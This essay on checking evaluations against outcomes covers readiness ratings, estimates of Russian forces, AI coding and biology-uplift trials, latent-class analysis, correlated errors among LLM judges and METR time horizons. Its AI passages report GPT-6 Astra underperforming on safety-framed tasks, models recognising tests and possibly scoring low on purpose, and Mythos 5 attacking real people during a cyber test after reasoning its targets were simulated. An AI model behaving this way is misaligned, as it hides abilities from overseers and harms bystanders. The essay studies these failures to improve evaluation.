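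The overall percentage is a poor guide to that question, as later figures show. DefenceTalk's *MoD Hits Military Readiness Target Two Years Early* (2006) reported the ministry's announcement that it had beaten its readiness target ahead of schedule. By the end of 2007, the ministry expected to miss the same target, according to the Defence Committee's *Fifth Special Report*. Scores can fall simply because units are away fighting and can't prepare for anything else, and rise when those units come home and get new equipment, as many did after the invasion of Iraq.

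### Western estimates of Russian forces

Analysts also rate foreign armies, usually with much less information than a commander has about a battalion. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested some of those ratings. Some US intelligence officials had reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days and the war to end within weeks, but the Russian advance on the city failed with heavy losses. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), concluded that the expert community had "grossly overestimated" Russia's military capabilities and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting.

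One explanation is that analysts relied on what they could count. In his foreword to that study, reprinted in NIPP's *Documentation 4.4* (2024), the historian Hew Strachan recalls that Russia was reported to have 900,000 active troops, more than four times Ukraine's 209,000. But the Russian force on the border was reported at only 175,000, smaller than Ukraine's active force. Strachan argues that analysts gave too little weight to will and morale, and treated peacetime measurements as predictions of wartime performance.

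British, American and Canadian teams had better evidence, because they had spent years training Ukrainian soldiers and had seen what the soldiers could do. In Britain at least, according to Strachan, officials filed the trainers' reports as records of defence cooperation and did not share them at a higher level as evidence of Ukraine's preparedness.

Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, blames politics more than method for overestimates of Russia's army. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, many Western politicians and commentators went from dismissing the army to exaggerating its strength. Specialists on the Russian military warned against this, and had written for years about its corruption, poor morale and command problems. But a frightening picture of Russia suited people who wanted to spend more on Western defence.

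Renz also doubts that better analysis would have predicted the result. Morale and leadership are hard to measure, and their effects depend on the circumstances. The same weaknesses had not stopped Russia from achieving its aims in Crimea or Syria. Military power also depends on the opponent, and few Western scholars studied Ukraine's army.

Christopher Dougherty, a defence analyst writing in War on the Rocks in June 2022, offers a third explanation. Estimates assumed that Russia would fight according to its doctrine, and it mostly did not. Its army was supposed to fight in groups of about 800 troops that combined infantry, armoured vehicles, artillery and air defence. In its worst battles, commanders apparently sent small units forward without that support. The essay, also published by the think tank CNAS (2022), adds that the initial war plan had no single overall commander and that falsified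 reports were a problem in the Russian forces.

The explanations lead to different remedies. If analysts measured the wrong things, they should measure more of the right ones. If politicians ignored good analysis, better measurements will not help much. If Russia used its army badly, the ratings may have been roughly right about how the army would have performed had it fought as it trained. That last defence is convenient, because an analyst can make it after almost any failed forecast, but it can be tested. If Dougherty is right, Russian units that fought in their full groups should have done clearly better than units in similar battles that did not.

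Nobody can settle how wrong the experts were, because there is no agreed list of their forecasts. Renz writes that none of the specialists who discussed a possible invasion confidently predicted victory within days or weeks. But Renz counts only people with relevant language skills and a record of research on Russia's forces, while Cohen and O'Brien criticise the "expert community" as a whole. A proper count would have required a list of dated forecasts with probabilities, collected from a fixed group before the invasion.

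Strachan's point about the trainers' reports is the best evidence that some of the error was avoidable, since those reports already existed and were directly relevant. Renz is right about the limits of rating one side alone, because even a perfect rating of the Russian army could not have predicted the result without a rating of Ukraine's. The estimates may also have changed the war they were meant to predict. Cohen and O'Brien say that pessimism about Ukraine's chances reduced the military aid it received before the invasion, though Renz considers such effects hard to verify in hindsight.

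### Requirements for a stand-in criterion

Before comparing ratings with a harder exercise or a past war, an auditor should check that the comparison meets these conditions:

- **Relevance.** The stand-in has to test the same ability as the rating's claim, under conditions closer to the real event. Someone should be able to explain why success in one would lead to success in the other. Being harder is not enough.
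- **Independence.** The people who judge the result should not know the rating or gain from confirming it.
- **Timing.** The evaluators must record the rating first, and the result must come before the unit has changed much.
- **A full range of cases.** The comparison needs units with low ratings as well as high ones, and warnings that came to nothing as well as those that came true.
- **Rules set in advance.** The auditor should decide what will count as a failure, and which cases to exclude, before anyone knows the outcome.

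## Comparing AI test results with performance outside the test

Many claims about AI are easier to check against real outcomes than a readiness rating is. Programmers use AI every working day, so if a benchmark score is supposed to show that a model helps them, an auditor can measure whether it does. AI companies also give their own models research tasks and can count how many the models finish.

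Other claims cannot be checked against real outcomes before the developer decides whether to release the model. Catastrophic misuse is too dangerous to stage, and rare misbehaviour shows up too late. If a model does something seriously harmful in one session in a million, testers who run 10,000 sessions have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. At the same rate, a service with 100 million sessions a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

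### Coding tests and working programmers

METR ran the best-known field trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet built in.

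The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent interval: 2 to 39 percent). Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent. An auditor who had surveyed the developers instead of timing them would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved more than 60 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which seems hard to square with a slowdown. But the benchmark counts how often a model solves a problem alone, while the trial measured how long a person takes with its help. Suppose that a task takes time T by hand and that trying AI first costs time c, for writing instructions, waiting and checking. If the result is usable with probability p, and the developer otherwise starts again by hand, the expected time is

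c + (1 − p) × T

Trying AI first saves time on average only if the attempt takes less time than the chance of a usable result multiplied by the time the task takes without AI. For a two-hour task and a 40 percent chance of a usable result, the attempt must take less than 48 minutes. Developers who know their code well need less time without AI, and their high standards make a usable result less likely, so findings about them may not hold for beginners or unfamiliar code.

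The models in that trial are now nearly two years old. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. This time, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI.

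Withholding tasks can bias the result a lot. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so that it saves 25 percent overall. If developers hold back half of the tasks where it helps, the trial will show a saving of only 17 percent. The time AI saves becomes harder to measure this way as AI becomes more useful. METR concluded that it had to change the design.

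### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and breaks nothing that the tests don't cover. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. The models' success rate based on the maintainers' decisions was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated score.

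Maintainers are also an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes in the study, all of which the projects had adopted. After METR adjusted for this, about half of the passing AI changes still fell short. The models, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, also had no chance to revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. The study is therefore good evidence that the benchmark overstates how often a model's first attempt is acceptable, but weaker evidence about how useful the model is to someone who gives it feedback.

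### Research tasks inside an AI company

A company can get quicker evidence from work it already gives to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

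Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can need substantial correction, so the success rate also depends on how carefully someone checks it.

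Researchers also change which tasks they delegate, and OpenAI warned that this could explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79 percent on monitoring tasks and 25 percent on coding tasks, but researchers increased the share of monitoring tasks from 20 to 50 percent, the overall rate would rise from 36 to 52 percent. An auditor could remove this effect by giving the March and October models the same random sample of tasks.

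*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, compares such internal data with forecasts based on METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

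The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain for several reasons. The benchmark figure is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. The benchmark's task lengths are also based on how long skilled programmers take, and specialists may work up to ten times faster, which could reduce the gap to three- or fourfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. If the same is true of research tasks, a ratio of hours to minutes exaggerates the difference in ability.

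The length of task that agents are said to handle also depends on the success rate chosen. In OpenAI's October figures, success falls slowly, from 46 to 35 percent as tasks double in length. If the odds of success change at that rate for shorter tasks, the same agents would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes and 50 percent of the time on tasks of a little over two hours.

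### What a valid randomized trial needs

Internal records show what people did with AI, but not what would have happened without it. A randomized trial estimates this by randomly assigning access to AI, so that the groups with and without access are otherwise the same on average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes what can still go wrong in these trials.

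People in the control group may use AI anyway. If AI raises success from 20 to 40 percent, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the control group will succeed 25 percent of the time and the measured benefit will shrink from 20 percentage points to 15. People in the AI group may also pass on what they learned from it to colleagues in the control group, so researchers sometimes have to randomize whole teams. If the company updates the model during the trial, the results will combine the effects of two versions. Researchers should fix the version in advance and monitor whether participants follow instructions.

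The baseline in a study has to match the claim the study is used to support. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds refer to increasing what people can do but don't specify whether those people already have AI. A new model might help people much more than a search engine does, but almost no more than last year's model. Either baseline can be useful, but a developer who uses the older model should not report "no uplift" to readers who will assume the comparison was with a search engine.

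The outcome must also reflect the ability in question. AI can make a report longer and more fluent without making it more correct, and graders may score it higher anyway. It helps if the graders don't know who had AI, though they may still guess from the style.

For new causal claims, the guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping the usual statistical power of 80 percent then takes about 70 percent more participants. METR's 2025 result, whose interval came within 2 points of zero, would not meet the stricter threshold. This threshold is sensible for showing that AI has an effect, but it would be dangerous for showing that AI does not help attackers, because a small trial would almost always appear reassuring. For a safety claim, the auditor should look at the upper end of the interval and ask whether an effect that large would be acceptable.

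### Trials with novices

The closest ethical substitute for observing misuse is a trial in which beginners attempt harmless tasks that need some of the same skills. Researchers give one group access to AI and the other access only to the internet.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran such a trial in a biology laboratory with 153 novices. The tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. A later analysis of the combined data estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

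The trial found no clear benefit but did not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances. The sequence was also so difficult that almost everyone failed, which made any difference on the main measure hard to detect.

Another trial, by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The participants, models and tasks differed from Active Site's, so the contrast between the two trials' results does not isolate the effect of laboratory work. But the contrast is a good reason not to treat written answers about biology as a measure of laboratory skill, which also depends on steady hands and noticing contaminated samples.

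Both trials leave out much of what a real attack would involve. An attacker may have money, accomplices and years to practise, and has to get materials without being caught. The trials also estimate an average effect, while a catastrophe might need only one unusually capable person. If AI made the decisive difference for one novice in 1,000, a group of 77 would have about a 7 percent chance of including such a person. A small effect in these trials is therefore weak evidence of safety. A large effect on realistic tasks would be much stronger evidence of danger, though an attacker would still have to complete the steps that the trial left out.

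### Weak elicitation

In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, the models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Professional evaluators can also fail to use a model's full abilities.

Results on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students, show how much scores can change. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team reported 29 percent and another group 72 percent. By the end of the year, Palisade Research had reached 95 percent by combining ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Some of the increase came from newer models, so it does not measure elicitation alone. Still, within months, AI could do far more than the 29 percent score suggested.

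A limit on the number of tokens a model may use can also lower its test results. Raising the limit barely helped in the joint exercise of July 2025, but by May 2026 the limit had become a real constraint. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its cyber tests, which were capped at 2.5 million tokens, understated what the newest models could do (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In other experiments, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that recent models benefited most from larger limits. An auditor therefore can't rely on the 2025 finding that raising the limit made little difference.

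Giving every model the same cap of 2.5 million tokens still lets evaluators compare models fairly, but the resulting score doesn't estimate the most an attacker could achieve. Even without a cap, AISI would have had trouble estimating the upper limit of the newest models' ability from its tests, because those models failed too few of the short tasks.

Models can also perform worse because of how a task is presented. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. According to results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden grading checklist when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as capabilities research. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. A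 researcher on the project said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically, and suggested that it might treat the safety tasks as dubious without openly refusing them.

Matched tasks can reveal a problem to an auditor even when no one knows the model's true ability. If the tasks differ only in how they are described, the scores should be the same. When the scores differ, at least one is below what the model can do. The higher score may also be too low, so the auditor should treat it as a minimum.

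### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is probably being tested. The usual worry is that an aware model will behave better than it would elsewhere, which can make a dangerous model look safe because its score on a test of good conduct is too high. Weak elicitation can have the same effect by making the score on a test of hacking ability too low.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure. OpenAI found more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

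To show that a model can tell tests from real use, an auditor needs to know how often it mentions being evaluated in both settings. A rate of 96 percent in tests is not enough, because a model that mentioned being evaluated in every conversation would score 100 percent without telling the two apart. OpenAI has published the rate in real use for six models. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of cases in a safety test and 4.6 to 23.5 percent in comparable real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). These models clearly responded to some difference between the two settings, although they also sometimes mentioned being evaluated when they were not.

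A model that rarely writes in its reasoning that it is being tested may still be aware of the test. Researchers mostly count these written statements, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that the company's models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The risk report adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, in which case awareness would lower the score.

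#### What the models thought the test was for

OpenAI's six-model comparison, reported in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), matched a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of people using OpenAI's coding tool. Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so the test made them look less safe than they were in use.

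The likely reason is that many models misunderstood the test. Some thought it was testing whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in the material, which may have led them to dismiss a genuine warning as a trick. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted instructions.

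Those figures alone could mislead, because a model that understands a situation better might both guess the purpose and behave well. Hsu and Arnesen therefore tested the effect of telling models the purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered its success. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose affect behaviour. The size of the gap between test and real use is less certain, because the real situations matched the test only approximately. All six models came from one company, so the results don't show how models from other developers behave.

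#### Reading a result from a model that suspects a test

Some failures matter even if the model thought the situation was artificial. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

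Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is a good starting point, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a test can do real damage. But Hsu and Arnesen's results show that a confusing test can also cause a failure. To check for this, an auditor can repeat the test with its purpose stated correctly. If the failure persists, confusion about the purpose is a less likely explanation. If it disappears, the auditor still needs to find out how often real users' situations would confuse the model in the same way.

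Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because the test's stated purpose may have caused that behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that test awareness can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use, but OpenAI still uses fixed tests to compare models and detect when behaviour gets worse. These comparisons work best when the models respond to the test in similar ways. If a new version recognises the test more often than the old one, or understands its purpose better, its score can improve while its behaviour in use stays the same. An auditor should therefore ask for each version's test score and the gap between its behaviour in the test and in use.

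## Checking a test against other imperfect tests

An auditor without right answers to check a test against may still have other imperfect tests of the same thing. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the auditor can estimate each test's accuracy from how often they agree.

Doctors needed such a method before AI evaluators did, because many diseases have no perfect test. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The calculation starts from a guess about each patient, such as the majority opinion, and estimates how often each observer would be wrong if that guess were right. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call the unknown condition a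 latent class, and methods of this kind latent-class analysis.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose everyone in a group takes two tests for a disease. There are four possible pairs of results, and their shares must add up to 100 percent, so the data give only three independent numbers. That isn't enough to find the five unknowns, which are the share of people who have the disease and each test's false positive and false negative rates.

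Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by adding a second group with a different disease rate. The second group adds three observed numbers but only one unknown, its disease rate. Using a third test on a single group also works.

| Design | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two groups | 6 | 6 |
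| Three tests, one group | 7 | 7 |

The count is right only if the tests err independently among people with the same true condition. The two-group design also requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, add that the design can perform very poorly if the disease is about equally common in both groups.

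Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They had results for 555 people from a US school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 percent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 percent. The sanatorium's researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis they had confirmed by growing the bacteria. The tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent of those patients.

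The estimates were good, but this was an easy case. The two groups were so different that a simpler method, which treated the Mantoux test as perfect, gave nearly the same error rates for the Tine test. The laboratory results also checked only the missed cases, not the false alarms.

An auditor of readiness ratings could try using active and National Guard battalions as the two groups, if a smaller share of Guard battalions is ready at any given time. But if evaluators expect less of the Guard and grade it more leniently, their error rates will differ between the groups and the method will fail. There is also no laboratory test for readiness. The calculation will divide battalions into whichever two classes best explain the grades, and the auditor still has to argue that the battalions in one of those classes are the ready ones.

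### Three judges without an answer key

A simplified example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Three judges each mark a set of AI answers as acceptable or unacceptable. A judge's accuracy p is the same on both kinds of answer, and the judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If b = 2p − 1, so that b is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, this simplifies to

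2a − 1 = b₁b₂

Suppose that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of the answers, judges 1 and 3 on 68 percent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The three products are then 0.48, 0.36 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the one that does not gives

b₁² = 0.48 × 0.36 ÷ 0.24 = 0.72

This makes b₁ about 0.85 and judge 1's accuracy about 0.92. Dividing 0.48 and 0.36 by b₁ gives the values of b for judges 2 and 3, whose accuracies are about 0.78 and 0.71. (The square root could also be negative, which would mean that all three judges are usually wrong. The auditor has to rule that out on other grounds.)

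Now suppose that judges 2 and 3 learned from similar material and share some of their errors. They are both wrong on about 15 percent of the answers, when independent judges with their accuracies would both be wrong on about 6 percent. Each is exactly as accurate as before, but they now agree 80 percent of the time. Their product rises to 0.60, and the same formula gives very different results:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
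|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Estimate when judges 2 and 3 share errors | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

When judges are checked against each other and most of them make the same errors, the most accurate judge can appear to be the least accurate. This could easily happen with readiness ratings. If a commander and the next higher headquarters both overlook weaknesses that would damage the commander's career, an outside observer who reports those weaknesses will seem the least accurate of the three.

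The three agreement rates can't reveal shared errors, because some set of three accuracies will fit almost any three rates. A fourth judge helps a little, because four judges have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so the rates can be inconsistent with independence. If judges 2 and 3 share errors and judge 4 is independent of the others, b₁b₂ × b₃b₄ and b₁b₃ × b₂b₄ will match, but b₁b₄ × b₂b₃ will be too large. The auditor would then know that some judges share errors, but would see the same mismatch if judges 1 and 4 were the ones sharing them. If all four shared errors to a similar degree, there might be no mismatch at all.

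### A case where the truth was known

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests often share errors because they measure the same substance or all tend to miss mild cases. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, show how much shared errors can distort estimates of accuracy. They took the results of three hearing tests on 666 subjects, estimated the tests' accuracy as if nobody knew who had impaired hearing, and then compared the estimates with the known answers.

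| | Impaired subjects detected: estimate | Impaired subjects detected: actual | False alarms: estimate | False alarms: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| Test 2 | 76% | 63% | 13% | 36% |
| Test 3 | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

Latent-class analysis made all three tests look much more accurate than they were. For the 207 subjects who tested positive on all three, it estimated a 99 percent chance of impairment, but only 63 percent were impaired. Pepe and Janes strongly advise against using it with only three tests, since the data can't show whether the tests err independently.

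With more tests, an analyst can model the errors the tests share, but different models of those errors can fit the data about equally well and give different accuracy estimates. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarises work by the statisticians Albert and Dodd, who found it nearly impossible to tell such models apart. They also found that if the true answer is available for even a small percentage of cases, the estimates hardly depend on which model the analyst chose. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore usually pay to investigate a few cases thoroughly before paying for another cheap test.

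### Language models share mistakes

AI judges tend to share mistakes, as judges who learned from similar material do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models scored too high, because the key counted mistakes they shared with that model as correct.

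A simple formula estimates how much independent information a panel of k judges provides when their errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of the gap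 between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel.

Newer judges are more accurate but may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known preference. Each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

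Some of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key. Suppose that 4 percent of the key is wrong and that each judge independently errs on 4 percent of the pairs. Each judge will appear to be about 92 percent accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had only a small effect, but they tested this on a panel of ten weaker judges. Those judges were right only about 63 percent of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference to their error rates.

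Faulty answer keys are less of a problem when models forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 forecasting questions. But some of this correlation may come from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The evidence that AI models share mistakes is strong, but the size of the correlation depends on the task and on how researchers define an error.

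Taking a majority vote does not reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since nobody could have identified the best model without an answer key. Choosing more varied judges can help, but it does not guarantee a more accurate vote. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet on the same pairs, the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5 percent accurate, slightly below the 93.3 percent achieved by just the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

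Evaluators with only one AI judge can have it rate each item several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a latent-class model to estimate from these ratings how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer. But a judge that misunderstands an item will probably misunderstand it every time, so the analyst can't treat the repeated ratings as independent.

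Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule, which is close to Albert and Dodd's remedy. But some questions have no single trusted answer, such as whether a reply is offensive, because careful people may disagree. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined the usual practice of combining several human ratings into one "correct" label and choosing the judge that agrees with it most. They found that this practice can select a judge that performs as much as 34 percent worse than the one their alternative methods select. If six people out of ten find a reply acceptable, the majority label leaves out the four who object. An auditor should keep the individual ratings and check whether the judge's verdicts reflect that disagreement.

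### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Two tests can also agree because they measure the same wrong thing. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this. The investigator measures at least two qualities, each by at least two methods. Measurements of the same quality should correlate well even when the methods differ, which is called convergent evidence. They should also correlate better than measurements of different qualities, even those made by the same method, which is called discriminant evidence. This approach fits Cronbach and Meehl's idea of testing the theory around a construct.

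Suppose that commanders rate their battalions' gunnery and vehicle maintenance, while outsiders score gunnery on a firing range and maintenance by inspecting the vehicles. The commanders' gunnery ratings have a correlation of 0.35 with the range scores, but 0.75 with the same commanders' maintenance ratings. Battalions that are good at gunnery could also be good at maintenance, but the two sets of outside scores have a correlation of only 0.2. The commanders are therefore probably recording a general impression of the battalion in both ratings.

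AI benchmarks can fail in the same way. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. This is the kind of method effect that worried Campbell and Fiske.

Discriminant evidence also helps check AI judges. Developers sometimes label one answer in a pair as better because of how they produced it, for example with a stronger model. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, a rule that always picks the longer answer will match the labels without considering the content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that when such a superficial rule scores close to the maximum, a judge's agreement with the labels is uninformative, however high it is and even if every label is correct. An auditor can test a few crude rules on the same labels and count only the judge's improvement over them.

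### Estimating hidden abilities from benchmarks

Researchers who have many benchmark scores often try to reduce them to a few underlying abilities. Factor analysis, the traditional method, uses nearly the same algebra as the three-judge example. In its simplest form, a single hidden factor accounts for the correlation r between any two tests:

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

Here λ measures how closely a test follows the factor. The weakness is the same. If two tests share a scoring format, their correlation goes up, and the format may be mistaken for part of the ability.

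Model size is a particular problem, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Kearns found that extracted "capabilities" are often stand-ins for size, and built a statistical model in which size affects the abilities, and the abilities together with measurement error determine the scores. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, after allowing for complexity, and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. This is a sensible way to handle size, because larger models may really be better at reasoning, and subtracting the effect of size would then remove some of that ability too. But good predictions do not prove that a factor labelled "reasoning" measures reasoning.

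Item-response models use the answers to individual questions. A common version adds one number, c, to the formula in which Keller and colleagues related the chance of a correct answer (p) to a system's ability (a) and a question's difficulty (d):

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = c × a − d

The new number measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. As Jo and Wilson point out, two systems with the same percentage of correct answers can then get different ability estimates, because they failed different questions. The model also helps an auditor find faulty questions. If weak systems pass a question more often than strong ones do, the answer key may be wrong.

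These models usually assume that systems with the same ability differ only by chance in which questions they answer correctly. The systematic errors that Jo and Wilson describe break this assumption. A system that struggles with one answer format, for example, may fail every question that uses it, and its estimated ability will then depend on how many such questions the benchmark contains.

### METR's time horizon

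An ability of 1.3 on a statistical scale means little to most people. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by expressing ability in human working time. METR uses 228 software tasks, and skilled engineers attempted each one, typically about four times. METR averaged the times of the successful attempts, but for 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. It then ran each AI system on the tasks and fitted

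log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how fast success declines as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. METR's chart of these horizons rises exponentially, and it has become some of the best-known evidence of how fast AI is advancing.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 26 AI systems. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve, and in one version they also estimated each task's difficulty with an item-response model. The link between human time and difficulty was close to a straight line, except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat.

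A flat stretch can make a small improvement look very large. In the extreme case, where all tasks between two and 30 minutes are equally hard for AI, a system that solved 49 percent of them would have a horizon of about two minutes, and a successor that solved 51 percent would have a horizon of about 30 minutes. On METR's chart, a rise from three minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, but according to Nguyen and Fithian the first rise is much easier to achieve.

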